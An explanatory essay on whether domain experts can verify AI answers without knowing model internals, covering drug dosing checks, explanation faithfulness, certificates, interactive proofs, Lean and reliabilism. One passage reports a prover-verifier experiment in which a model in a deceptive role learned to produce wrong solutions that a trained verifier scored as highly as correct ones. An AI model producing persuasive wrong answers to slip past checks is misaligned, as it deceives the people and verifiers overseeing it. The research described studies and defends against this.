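# Can a domain expert verify an AI system's answers without knowing how the model works?

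## What an expert verifies, and two kinds of explanation

Doctors, pharmacists, lawyers, scientists and mathematicians now receive draft answers from AI systems and have to decide whether to act on them. They are domain experts, meaning that they have training in the subject of the answer but need not know anything about AI models. Verifying an answer means establishing that this particular answer is correct, using a check that could have failed. Finding an answer sensible is not enough, because wrong answers can seem sensible too. Whether an expert can verify an answer without knowing how the model works depends first on what she wants to find out about the answer.

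### Why nobody can read a model's reasoning off its parameters

Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which take in a text and predict how it continues. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic then adjust each list based on the tokens before it, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Billions of numbers, called parameters, control this arithmetic. An automatic procedure, not a programmer, tunes them until the model predicts large quantities of text well. Developers then train the model further to give answers that human raters prefer.

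Engineers therefore know the hardware, the arithmetic and the training goal, but still cannot say what procedure a model follows when it answers a given question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do. Its researchers needed a few hours to understand what their tools showed for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the tools captured only a fraction of the computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, still describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

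### Three questions about one answer

Suppose a doctor plans to prescribe dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, to an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Her blood creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL. The kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product, so a raised level suggests that they are working poorly. A model recommends 75 mg twice daily instead of the usual 150 mg. The reasons given are that her kidney clearance is about 28 mL/min and that the label calls for the lower dose at that level.

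A pharmacist who receives this recommendation can ask three things about it:

- Is the answer correct? That is, should this woman take 75 mg twice daily?
- Do the reasons support the answer? Her clearance has to come to 28 mL/min, and the label has to prescribe 75 mg at that clearance.
- What computation produced the answer? Somewhere in the model's layers, some series of operations made "75" the likely next token.

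A domain explanation gives reasons, sources or steps in the terms of the subject, and a domain expert can test them. In the pharmacist's case, these are the clearance figure and the label. Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of the computation inside the model that produced the answer. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025), for example, lists both a clear rationale and "causal attribution" among the things a doctor needs from an explanation. The pharmacist can test a rationale with a calculator and a label, but she cannot test an account of what caused the output.

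She starts with the clearance. The National Kidney Foundation, a US charity, publishes the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which dates from 1973 and estimates clearance from age, weight and creatinine, with a factor of 0.85 for women:

(140 − 80) × 60 / (72 × 1.5) × 0.85 ≈ 28 mL/min

Then she opens the label. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for dabigatran (revised June 2025) lists a dose for adults with atrial fibrillation of 150 mg twice daily if clearance is above 30 mL/min and 75 mg twice daily if it is between 15 and 30. The model's figures match these. Either step could have shown that the recommendation was wrong. Together they take a few minutes, and neither involves the model's internals.

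They involve more knowledge of the subject than the arithmetic suggests. The National Kidney Foundation advises against using Cockcroft-Gault for dosing, because laboratories have changed how they measure creatinine since 1973. Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny (2026), in *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care*, agree that the formula is outdated but point out that drug labels and the trials behind them still rest on it. They note that the labels for dabigatran's family of anticoagulants require this formula with the patient's actual weight. The choice of weight can change the dose. In one of their cases, a woman with obesity has a clearance of 77 mL/min by actual weight and 55 by adjusted weight, and the maximum dose of her blood-pressure drug changes at 60.

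Drug labels do not always specify which formula to use. *Renoprotective vs. Antihypertensive Dosing of Renin–Angiotensin System Inhibitors in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2026) reviewed the official texts of 282 blood-pressure products in Poland. In 190 of them the dose depends on creatinine clearance, and only three explicitly call for Cockcroft-Gault. An expert who checks a dose against the label therefore sometimes has to supply part of the standard herself by choosing the formula.

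Omissions are harder to check than statements. Suppose the woman also takes dronedarone, a heart-rhythm drug that raises the amount of dabigatran in the blood. The label advises against combining the two drugs at a clearance below 30 mL/min. The recommendation of 75 mg is then wrong, although every reason the model gave for it is true. Nothing in the answer points to the problem, so the pharmacist has to obtain the full list of medicines and compare dabigatran with each one. Such lists are long. The hundred geriatric hospital patients in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) went home with 11.4 medicines on average. The pharmacist still needs no access to the model, but her work now grows with the length of the list rather than the length of the answer. Computer scientists study when a certificate, extra material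 supplied with an answer, can make its correctness quick to check. The clearance calculation does this for one part of the recommendation, but it doesn't help her find the missing interaction.

### How the questions come apart

An answer can be right even when the reasons given for it are wrong. Suppose the model recommends 75 mg because the patient is 80 years old and weighs 60 kg. Those thresholds belong to apixaban, a different anticoagulant. Under its FDA label, the dose is halved for patients with at least two of three characteristics: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. In atrial fibrillation, age and weight affect the dabigatran dose only through the clearance formula. The mistake doesn't harm this patient, but the same reasoning would also give 75 mg to a woman of the same age and weight with a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL, who has a clearance of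 about 47 mL/min and should take 150 mg. A pharmacist who compares only the final dose with the label would miss the mistake until such a patient arrived.

A wrong answer can come with plausible reasons that make it look right to a reader who has not checked it. If the model leaves out the factor of 0.85, it calculates a clearance of 33 mL/min, which is above the threshold, and recommends 150 mg, twice the labelled dose. The answer still looks right because the formula looks familiar, the remaining arithmetic is correct and the quotation from the label is accurate.

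Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) report real cases of this kind in *User Beware*. In mid-2025 they gave six chatbots, mostly in the free versions, three difficult antibiotic-dosing problems and compared the answers with a consensus they had drawn from the literature. For a two-year-old on a machine that replaces kidney function, Claude correctly worked out the clearance and applied standard equations to a published model of the drug. It then recommended 320–400 mg a day without showing how the dose followed from the equations. For a 10 kg child, that is 32–40 mg/kg a day, well below the consensus of 80–120 mg/kg. The answer also contained a tenfold conversion error.

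In the study, using appropriate equations was a poor indicator that a chatbot would recommend the right dose. ChatGPT used pharmacokinetic equations, which describe how the body takes up and clears a drug, in 15 of 18 answers, and the investigators judged them appropriate every time. Its doses scored 50% for agreement with the literature. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, never used such equations and scored 94%. The study included only three clinical cases, too few to rank the products, and newer versions may do better. But the results show why the pharmacist has to follow the reasoning all the way to the dose.

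The reasons can also be sound without being the ones the model used. The printed clearance calculation may be correct even if the model got the "75" some other way, perhaps from an association in the training text between dabigatran, old age and the lower dose. Anthropic's researchers found a small example in arithmetic, where Claude added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. The pharmacist's check still works because she recomputed the clearance and read the label herself. But she cannot conclude that the model will go through the same calculation for the next patient.

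An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), separated faithfulness from plausibility and noted that an explanation can have either property without the other. Faithfulness also differs from being right about the subject. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning against confusing faithfulness with "ground-truth argumentation for solving the task at hand". Faithfulness is also hard to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they must use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions.

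How much an explanation's unfaithfulness matters depends on what else the expert can check. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because its faithfulness has legal consequences. The judge also can't look up whether the defendant will reoffend, as the pharmacist can check a dose against the label. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues more generally that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct. That fits the judge better than the pharmacist, who wants to know whether the dose is correct. An unfaithful explanation still helps her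 find out if it leads her to the right formula and the right page of the label.

### One answer, a track record and a prediction

Verifying one answer, measuring how often a system is right, and predicting how it will behave on new questions are three different tasks. The pharmacist verifies the dose for one patient. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know the error rate over many patients and whether that rate will hold for future patients.

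Barbonus and colleagues measured such a record. In October 2024 they asked four chatbots whether the medicines of 100 geriatric patients needed adjusting for kidney function, in two languages and at two times, and scored all 1,600 answers for completeness, references and correct dosing. ChatGPT's median score in English was 76% of the maximum. But only eight patients had severely reduced kidney function and none had kidney failure, while 67 had normal or slightly reduced function. Scores for three of the four chatbots fell as kidney function declined. The woman in the example, with a clearance of 28 mL/min, would be in the severely reduced group, so the median score is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT answers questions about patients like her.

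A record may not apply even when the same question is asked again. In the study by Hambrick and colleagues, each investigator gave one chatbot the same prompts three times. The recommended daily dose varied by an average of 50% for OpenEvidence and 469% for ChatGPT, measured from the lowest dose each time. Barbonus and colleagues, however, found no significant change in overall scores after eight days. The two results are compatible because an average over many patients can stay stable while individual answers vary, and the critical-care cases were also harder. So the pharmacist's check of yesterday's answer does not verify today's answer to the same question.

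Predicting how a system will perform requires still more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. A track record supports a prediction to the extent that the new cases resemble the old ones and the developer has not changed the model since. Mechanistic understanding could in principle help. If researchers could show that a model always computes the clearance before it recommends a dose, the hospital would have a reason to trust it with kinds of patients on whom nobody had tested it. Present methods fall well short of that. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) notes that they replace the model with a simplified stand-in, that the stand-in leaves out part of the computation, and that human researchers supply the labels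 used to interpret the rest.

### Measuring the reviewer

Reviewers have track records too, which can be described by their catch rate, the share of wrong outputs they flag as wrong, and their false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs they flag. Neither rate means much alone, since a pharmacist who rejects every recommendation has a perfect catch rate. To measure either rate, researchers must already know which outputs are wrong, so many experiments use planted errors, which are mistakes the researchers put into the outputs on purpose.

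Together with the system's own error rate, the two numbers determine how many errors get through. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and that a pharmacist flags 6 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 correct ones. Her catch rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate 10%. She passes 85 recommendations, of which 4 are wrong, or 4.7%. In general, with an error rate e, a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f, the share of wrong answers among those that pass is

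e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

If 30 of 100 recommendations are wrong and the pharmacist performs exactly as before, 16% of what she passes is wrong.

Her catch rate may depend on the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. The pharmacist would make a commission error if she followed a wrong suggestion, such as 150 mg, and an omission error if she overlooked a problem, such as the dronedarone, because the machine did not point it out.

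*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment from 2017, tested software that displays alerts to prescribers. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to display a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition, where they prescribed electronically without any alerts. That software predates today's chatbots, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them. But the same participants caught more of the errors when they had no alerts, so the errors they missed were of a kind they could find without help.

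## What computer science proves about checking answers from an unknown source

The pharmacist could check the clearance with a calculator because the formula determines the right figure, whatever system produced it. Computer scientists have studied such checks since the 1970s. For some kinds of question, they have proved that a checker will catch almost every wrong answer without knowing anything about its source. These theorems are the best argument that an expert does not need to know how a model works, but they hold only under certain conditions.

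### Certificates

Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but checking them is easy. Someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 1,022,117 could try dividing it by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), and would succeed on the 169th attempt, with 1,009. Someone given the answer 1,009 × 1,013 can check it with one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. No published method can find two large primes from their 600-digit product in a feasible time on today's computers, but a laptop can multiply them at once. The multiplication shows whether the factors are correct, even if they came from a guess or a liar.

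Here the answer is its own certificate. Other answers need something extra. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) gives the example of the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Two divisions show that 18 divides both, but not that it is the largest number that does. So the program also supplies the multipliers 4 and −5, and the user checks that

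4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The wrong answer 9 also divides both numbers, but it has no such certificate, because 18 divides every sum of multiples of 252 and 198.

*A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) takes two requirements for certificates from earlier work by McConnell and colleagues. It should be easy to see why a valid certificate proves the answer, and easy to check that the certificate is valid. In the example, somebody has to think through the argument about divisors once, and after that each check is arithmetic.

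A user who doesn't check a certificate by hand has to trust a small checking program, which people can examine, instead of the large program that produced the answer. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes checking programs so simple that their correctness is evident. Yet around 2000, one of its authors and a colleague tried and failed to prove formally that such programs were correct. The 2013 framework later provided a way to do it.

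Certificates for negative answers tend to be longer than those for positive ones. Suppose a hospital asks whether any rota satisfies all its staffing rules. If the answer is yes, a suitable rota serves as the certificate, because the manager can check it against each rule. A certificate for a no has to rule out every possible rota. Programs that solve such problems can produce one, but it may be far longer than the list of rules.

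### Checking a program from the outside

Certificates require the producer to supply more than the answer, and many programs supply only the answer. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) describes a checker that needs no certificate. It treats the program as a black box, giving it inputs and reading its outputs without seeing how it works. The user chooses a small error probability α. If the program's output on the user's input is wrong, the checker must report a failure with probability at least 1 − α. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must pass the output with probability at least 1 − α. If the program is right on the user's input but wrong on others, the checker may do either.

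A project summary in the grant database Grantome contrasts checking a program's output with formal program verification, which proves before the program runs that it will be correct on all inputs. A check covers only one output of one run. Ordinary testing is easier than either, but it gives no mathematical guarantee, as another Grantome summary notes.

The checker often works by asking the program related questions. Suppose a program tells a chemist that two diagrams of numbered points joined by lines show different networks. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of the diagrams, renumbers its points at random, and asks the program whether the result is the same network as the first diagram. If the networks differ, a correct program answers yes whenever the coin chose the first diagram and no whenever it chose the second. If the networks are the same, the renumbered copy could equally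 have come from either diagram, so the program's answer has only a one-in-two chance of matching the coin toss. The probability that a wrong report of "different" passes 20 rounds is about one in a million.

### Freivalds' test, worked through

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test of whether two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, have been multiplied correctly. The standard method of multiplying matrices combines every row of the first with every column of the second, which takes a billion multiplications if each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns.

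Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row, and suppose that an AI system gives their product as C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The last number should be 50. The checker doesn't compute the product. She makes up a column r of zeros and ones by tossing a coin for each entry, multiplies it by B and the result by A, and compares this with C times r. If C is the true product, the two results always agree. For the false C, the four possible columns give the following:

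| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

Two of the four equally likely columns expose the error, so one random trial misses it with probability 1/2. Ten independent trials all miss it with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, so the catch rate is 99.9%. The false-alarm rate is zero. If 10 of every 100 products are wrong, the formula in the previous section gives an error rate of about 0.01% among the products that pass, compared with 4.7% for the imaginary pharmacist.

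The same bound holds for matrices of any size. Let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry d. The corresponding entry of Dr equals d times one entry of r, plus an amount that depends on the other entries of r. Once coin tosses have set those other entries, at most one of the two values 0 and 1 for the remaining entry can make the total zero, so the last toss reveals the error with probability at least 1/2. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, a trial takes at most three million multiplications, and ten trials take at most 30 million instead of a billion.

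The bound holds for each wrong C separately, and the only randomness is in the checker's own coin flips, so it does not matter whether C came from a faulty chip, a language model or a person who wanted to deceive her. She also does not have to assume that today's problem resembles earlier ones, as she would if she relied on a track record.

She has to toss the coins after C is final. A producer who knew in advance that she would use (1, 0) could put any error into the second column of C and still pass. Likewise, a lawyer who always checks the first three citations in a draft learns nothing certain about the others.

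### Interactive proofs and models that prove their answers

An interactive proof extends this kind of check to an exchange of questions and replies. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an exchange between a prover, which supplies an answer and replies to questions about it, and a verifier, a fast, randomized program that asks the questions and then accepts or rejects the answer. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may know exactly how the verifier works. Completeness means there is an honest prover whose correct answers the verifier always accepts. Soundness means the verifier accepts a wrong answer with at most a small probability, whatever the prover does. Such proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time.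 The verifier must need less computation than the honest prover, because otherwise it could solve the problem itself.

Amit and colleagues trained small language models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof of an answer was the pair of multipliers described above. A model with ordinary training gave the right answer 99.8% of the time but no proof. A model also trained on examples of valid proofs proved 60.3% of its answers. When those examples included intermediate steps of the calculation, the figure rose to 96.0%, with 98.6% of answers correct. A user who accepted only proven answers from this last model would never accept a wrong one, but for about 2.6% of questions she would get a right answer without a valid proof and have to ask again.

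This is a small demonstration. Each task needed its own model, and people had to design the verifier by hand. For most questions experts ask, nobody has written a verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) belongs to a line of work that trains the verifier as well.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a large model only to get the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became hard to follow. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training. The researchers then trained the large model against a much smaller one that acted as verifier. They rewarded the large model in one role for correct solutions that the verifier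 rated highly, and in a second role for wrong solutions that it rated highly. By the end, contractors could judge solutions from the first role as well as they had judged those of the initial model. However, these solutions were less accurate than those of the model trained only for right answers, a loss that the researchers call a legibility tax.

A trained verifier of this kind has no proof of soundness. In each round of the main experiment, the deceptive role eventually found wrong solutions that scored as high as correct ones, although this took longer in later rounds. In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, contractors also got worse at spotting the wrong solutions over the rounds.

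*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, a translator, rewrites the solution in a form that a weaker model can check. With small models, accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after it, while a single model doing both jobs reached 22.3%. The study did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The training rewards the translator for keeping the solver's answer and for convincing the verifier. Like the OpenAI training, it is meant to produce a domain explanation that a reader can test, but it does not establish whether that explanation is faithful.

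### Formal proof checkers and the formal statement

Mathematicians have verifiers that can check far more than divisors. Lean is a computer language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in symbols with exactly one meaning. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. This check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so the proof can come from a huge AI model that nobody understands. However, Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and a file can also add its own axioms. A producer could use either to assume the conclusion, so a reviewer has to make sure that the file contains neither.

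The kernel checks the proof of the formal statement, but a human has to confirm that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a standard theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is correct, one leaves out the condition that the set is not empty, and one swaps "there is" and "for every". Both errors can be seen in a simpler example. "There is a person in this room who is at least as tall as everyone in it" is true of every occupied room with a finite number of people, but false of an empty room, so the condition that the room is not empty is needed. Swapping the quantifiers gives "For everyone in this room, there is a person in it who is at least as tall". This is true of any room, because each person is as tall as himself, so proving it does not show that there is a tallest person.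 According to *The Faithfulness Gap*, current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept all three versions of the theorem.

*FaithSieve* (2026) lists other mistranslations, which add conditions, reverse an implication or weaken the conclusion. They are hard to notice because ordinary mathematical prose leaves much unsaid. *AIProver* (2026) gives the example of a text that assumes, without saying so, that a set is not empty. A model that translates the text has to fill in the assumption, and nothing indicates whether its guess is wrong. Translating from formal to ordinary language is more reliable, since a formal statement already contains every assumption. An expert who cannot read Lean can therefore get some help by having the formal statement translated back into ordinary language and comparing it with what she asked. But the translation back can also omit something, and the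 meaning of the formal statement depends on every definition it uses.

*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) treats this as the main way such projects fail. Its instructions to the model forbid weakening a claim to make it provable, and tell the model to leave a hard proof open instead: "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." Such instructions may reduce the errors, but somebody still has to read the statement.

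A Lean proof of the right statement may still be little evidence that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to write a false proof of a true theorem in Lean. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it verified the theorem even though the written proof was wrong. The researchers also found mismatches between text and code in the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI announced in 2026, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

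An engineer who wants to use the theorem can rely on Lean once she has confirmed that the formal statement matches it. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step of the written argument has to check that step, because Lean may have accepted a different step.

### When the checker makes mistakes

The theorems so far assume a checker who carries out every step correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop that assumption. In their model, a person reviews a claim from an LLM through a series of checks, without any access to the LLM's internal state. She rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and let c be the lowest probability that she performs a check correctly. A false claim then passes a check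 with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q)

For one trial of Freivalds' test, q is 1/2. If the expert performs each trial correctly 90% of the time, a false product passes one trial with probability at most 0.55 and ten trials with probability at most about 1 in 395. That is still useful, though worse than the 1 in 1024 she would get without mistakes. The effect on true products is larger. She performs all ten trials correctly only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and any slip could lead her to reject a correct product. Extra checks therefore make her less likely to accept a false answer but more likely to reject a true one.

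The theorem requires that c hold in every round, whatever the LLM writes and whatever mistakes the reviewer has already made without noticing. Both conditions can fail. If she has misunderstood the procedure, she will make the same mistake in all ten trials, so repetition won't help. And if a confident reply persuades her to skip a comparison, c falls exactly when the LLM is wrong, which is how automation bias would appear in this model. The theorem assumes a value for c, which only experiments with people can measure.

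Zhang and colleagues also show that several small checks can be safer than one large one. In their example, a person either multiplies two matrices directly or runs five trials of Freivalds' test, with the same total effort. The upper bound on the probability of accepting a false product is 6.2% for direct multiplication and 3.3% for the five trials, so only the trials meet the 5% target. But these figures depend on assumed values for how demanding each task is, and direct multiplication also meets the target if its assumed load is halved. Their simulations used a second LLM as the reviewer, and no human took part.

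Random checks are also much less effective when few of the possible checks would reveal an error. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference organiser who wants to confirm that a timetable has no clashes. She lists all the requirements, for example that two talks by the same speaker don't overlap, and checks one at random in each round. If one requirement out of 100 fails, each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. She needs 299 independent draws to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, which is more work than going through the whole list once. A wrong drug name in a discharge letter is similarly hard to find with random checks because it affects only one line, whereas a single wrong entry in Freivalds' test affects at least half of all possible trials.

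### Answers without a short certificate

All these results assume that the question has a definite right answer. Zhang and colleagues restrict their theorems to claims that some procedure can settle as true or false, and Amit and colleagues assume a function that assigns the correct output to every input. For much of what experts do, nobody can write down such a function.

A diagnosis, for example, may be wrong even if every symptom and laboratory value cited for it is accurate, because another disease can produce the same findings. In that case, the medical record contains no certificate for the diagnosis, and the doctor may need new evidence, such as a biopsy or the patient's response to treatment. For a forecast, the deciding evidence does not exist yet. If the forecast is a probability, even the outcome doesn't settle it, since a 30% risk of relapse is compatible with both a relapse and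 a recovery. Checking many forecasts against their outcomes can show whether the forecaster's percentages are reliable overall, but not whether a particular forecast was right.

The claim that nothing relevant is missing resembles the hospital's negative answer about rotas. If a legal memo overlooks a decisive precedent, that precedent is a short certificate that the memo is incomplete, but no comparable document proves that a memo is complete. At best, a lawyer can define a set of sources and search all of it, which could still miss a relevant precedent outside that set.

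For some questions, checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it. A delivery company can add up the distances on a proposed route and confirm that it is 500 km long. To confirm that no shorter route exists, it may have to search the alternatives again, and nobody knows a type of short proof that works for every such problem.

A check also assumes that its inputs are correct. If a nurse entered 60 kg for a patient who weighs 80 kg, the clearance calculation can be done correctly and still give the wrong result for that patient. Somebody who knows the case has to confirm that the question matches it, just as somebody has to confirm that a formal statement in mathematics matches the intended claim.

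| Kind of answer | What a check requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of a number; greatest common divisor with multipliers | A short calculation | Whether this was the right question |
| Product of two large matrices | A few random trials, with coins tossed after the answer is final | A small, known chance of a miss |
| Theorem with a Lean proof | Running the proof checker and reading the formal statement with its definitions | Whether the written proof is also right |
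| Drug dose under a published rule | Recalculating and reading the source | Whether the patient data are right and the rule applies |
| Best route or schedule | Often as much work as finding it | Costs or limits that the question left out |
| Claim that nothing relevant is missing | A complete list and a search through all of it | Anything outside the list |
| Diagnosis | New evidence from the patient | Other diseases that fit the new evidence too |
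| Forecast | Waiting for the outcome, and for probabilities, many outcomes | Whether the next forecast will be as good |

One recommendation can combine several of these kinds. The dabigatran dose, for example, depends on a calculation, a published rule, a claim that no interacting drug is missing, and a diagnosis.

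## Philosophical arguments about relying on a system one does not understand

Many diagnoses and forecasts come with no short proof that an expert could check, so she has to decide whether to rely on an answer she can't fully verify. Philosophers disagree about what would entitle her to rely on it. Some think a good track record is enough. Others think she needs reasons she can weigh for herself, or that somebody must be able to follow the process that produced the answer.

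### A good record as grounds for trust

Most people can know that there is a cup in front of them without knowing how vision works. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly yields true beliefs. Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma extended it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), using an imagined system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that if dose-AI is reliable, medical staff have good grounds to believe that a dose is right, even though nobody can follow the system's workings.

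Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators of reliability from the earlier paper:

- Verification and validation: developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data. For dose-AI, these could be doses that specialists worked out by hand and drug levels from patients' blood tests.
- Robustness analysis: researchers find out whether a result reflects the core of the model or an artefact, such as a poor simplification. It would be a bad sign if dose-AI's recommendation jumped after a tiny change in the patient's weight.
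- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of specialists who evaluate the system.

"Verification" here applies to the program as a whole, not to one answer. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) add that the list of indicators can be extended and that the degree of trust depends on which indicators are present. They accept a suggestion from one critic, Grote, that an estimate of the system's uncertainty could be another indicator.

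They prefer these indicators to explanations of the model because they think such explanations only move the problem to another program. Suppose engineers build a second program to explain a skin-cancer classifier, and it reports how a mole's size, shape and colour led to the classification. The doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may ignore variables that mattered. If she can't understand how it works either, she needs a third program to explain the second.

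Alex London uses the history of medicine to defend a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. In both cases, they had evidence that the drug helped. London adds that plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors, so a doctor who prefers a less accurate system because she can follow its reasoning may harm her patients. He would limit each system to the tasks for which researchers have tested its accuracy.

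*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) questions the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, but many algorithms change as they receive new information. How an algorithm works also depends on human choices, which is not true of aspirin. Chatbots can change too, because their developers can replace the underlying model without the doctor noticing. London's own restriction also excludes much of what people do with chatbots. A drug trial tests one treatment for one condition, while a general chatbot answers questions on which nobody has tested it.

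### How much a record says about one patient

Suppose a hospital tests dose-AI on 1,000 patients. It gives the right dose to 970 of 980 ordinary patients but to only 8 of 20 with a rare metabolic disorder. Its overall accuracy is 97.8%. A doctor who knows only this figure would greatly overestimate the system's accuracy for a patient with the disorder, for whom it is right 40% of the time.

Separate figures for the rare group help, but 20 patients are too few to show that the error rate is low. Even if dose-AI had been right about all of them, its true error rate for such patients could be 14%, since a system with that error rate gets 20 out of 20 right about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the hospital would need 299 such patients with no mistakes.

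A related difficulty is the generality problem, which Conee and Feldman set out in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). One recommendation is an example of many processes at once, such as dose-AI advising on any patient, on a woman over 80, or on a woman over 80 with this disorder in this hospital. Each process may have a different reliability, and reliabilism alone doesn't determine which one counts. A narrower group resembles the patient more closely but contains fewer cases to measure, and only one if the patient's combination of illnesses is unique.

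The formal definition of computational reliabilism does not solve this. Under that definition, the next results of a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. That can be true without giving the doctor a useful probability for the patient in front of her. Durán and Jongsma do recognise that reliability depends on the setting. They mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

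A reliable system can also become unreliable when circumstances change. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that assesses how serious a patient's cancer is. When patients who live near a toxic factory have unclear scans, the algorithm correctly assumes a severe form of the disease. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still makes the same assumption, so surgeons remove tumours that would never have harmed the patients. The mistake is hard to detect because a patient who recovers from unnecessary surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised controlled trials, not the reliabilist's indicators, would reveal the overtreatment.

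That conclusion may overstate the disagreement. A randomised trial validates a system against outcomes, and the list of indicators is open-ended, so a reliabilist could add trials. But trials take years, and someone must first suspect that a new one is needed. A doctor who saw the patient's address among the reasons for a diagnosis could ask about the factory the same day.

### Advice with reasons

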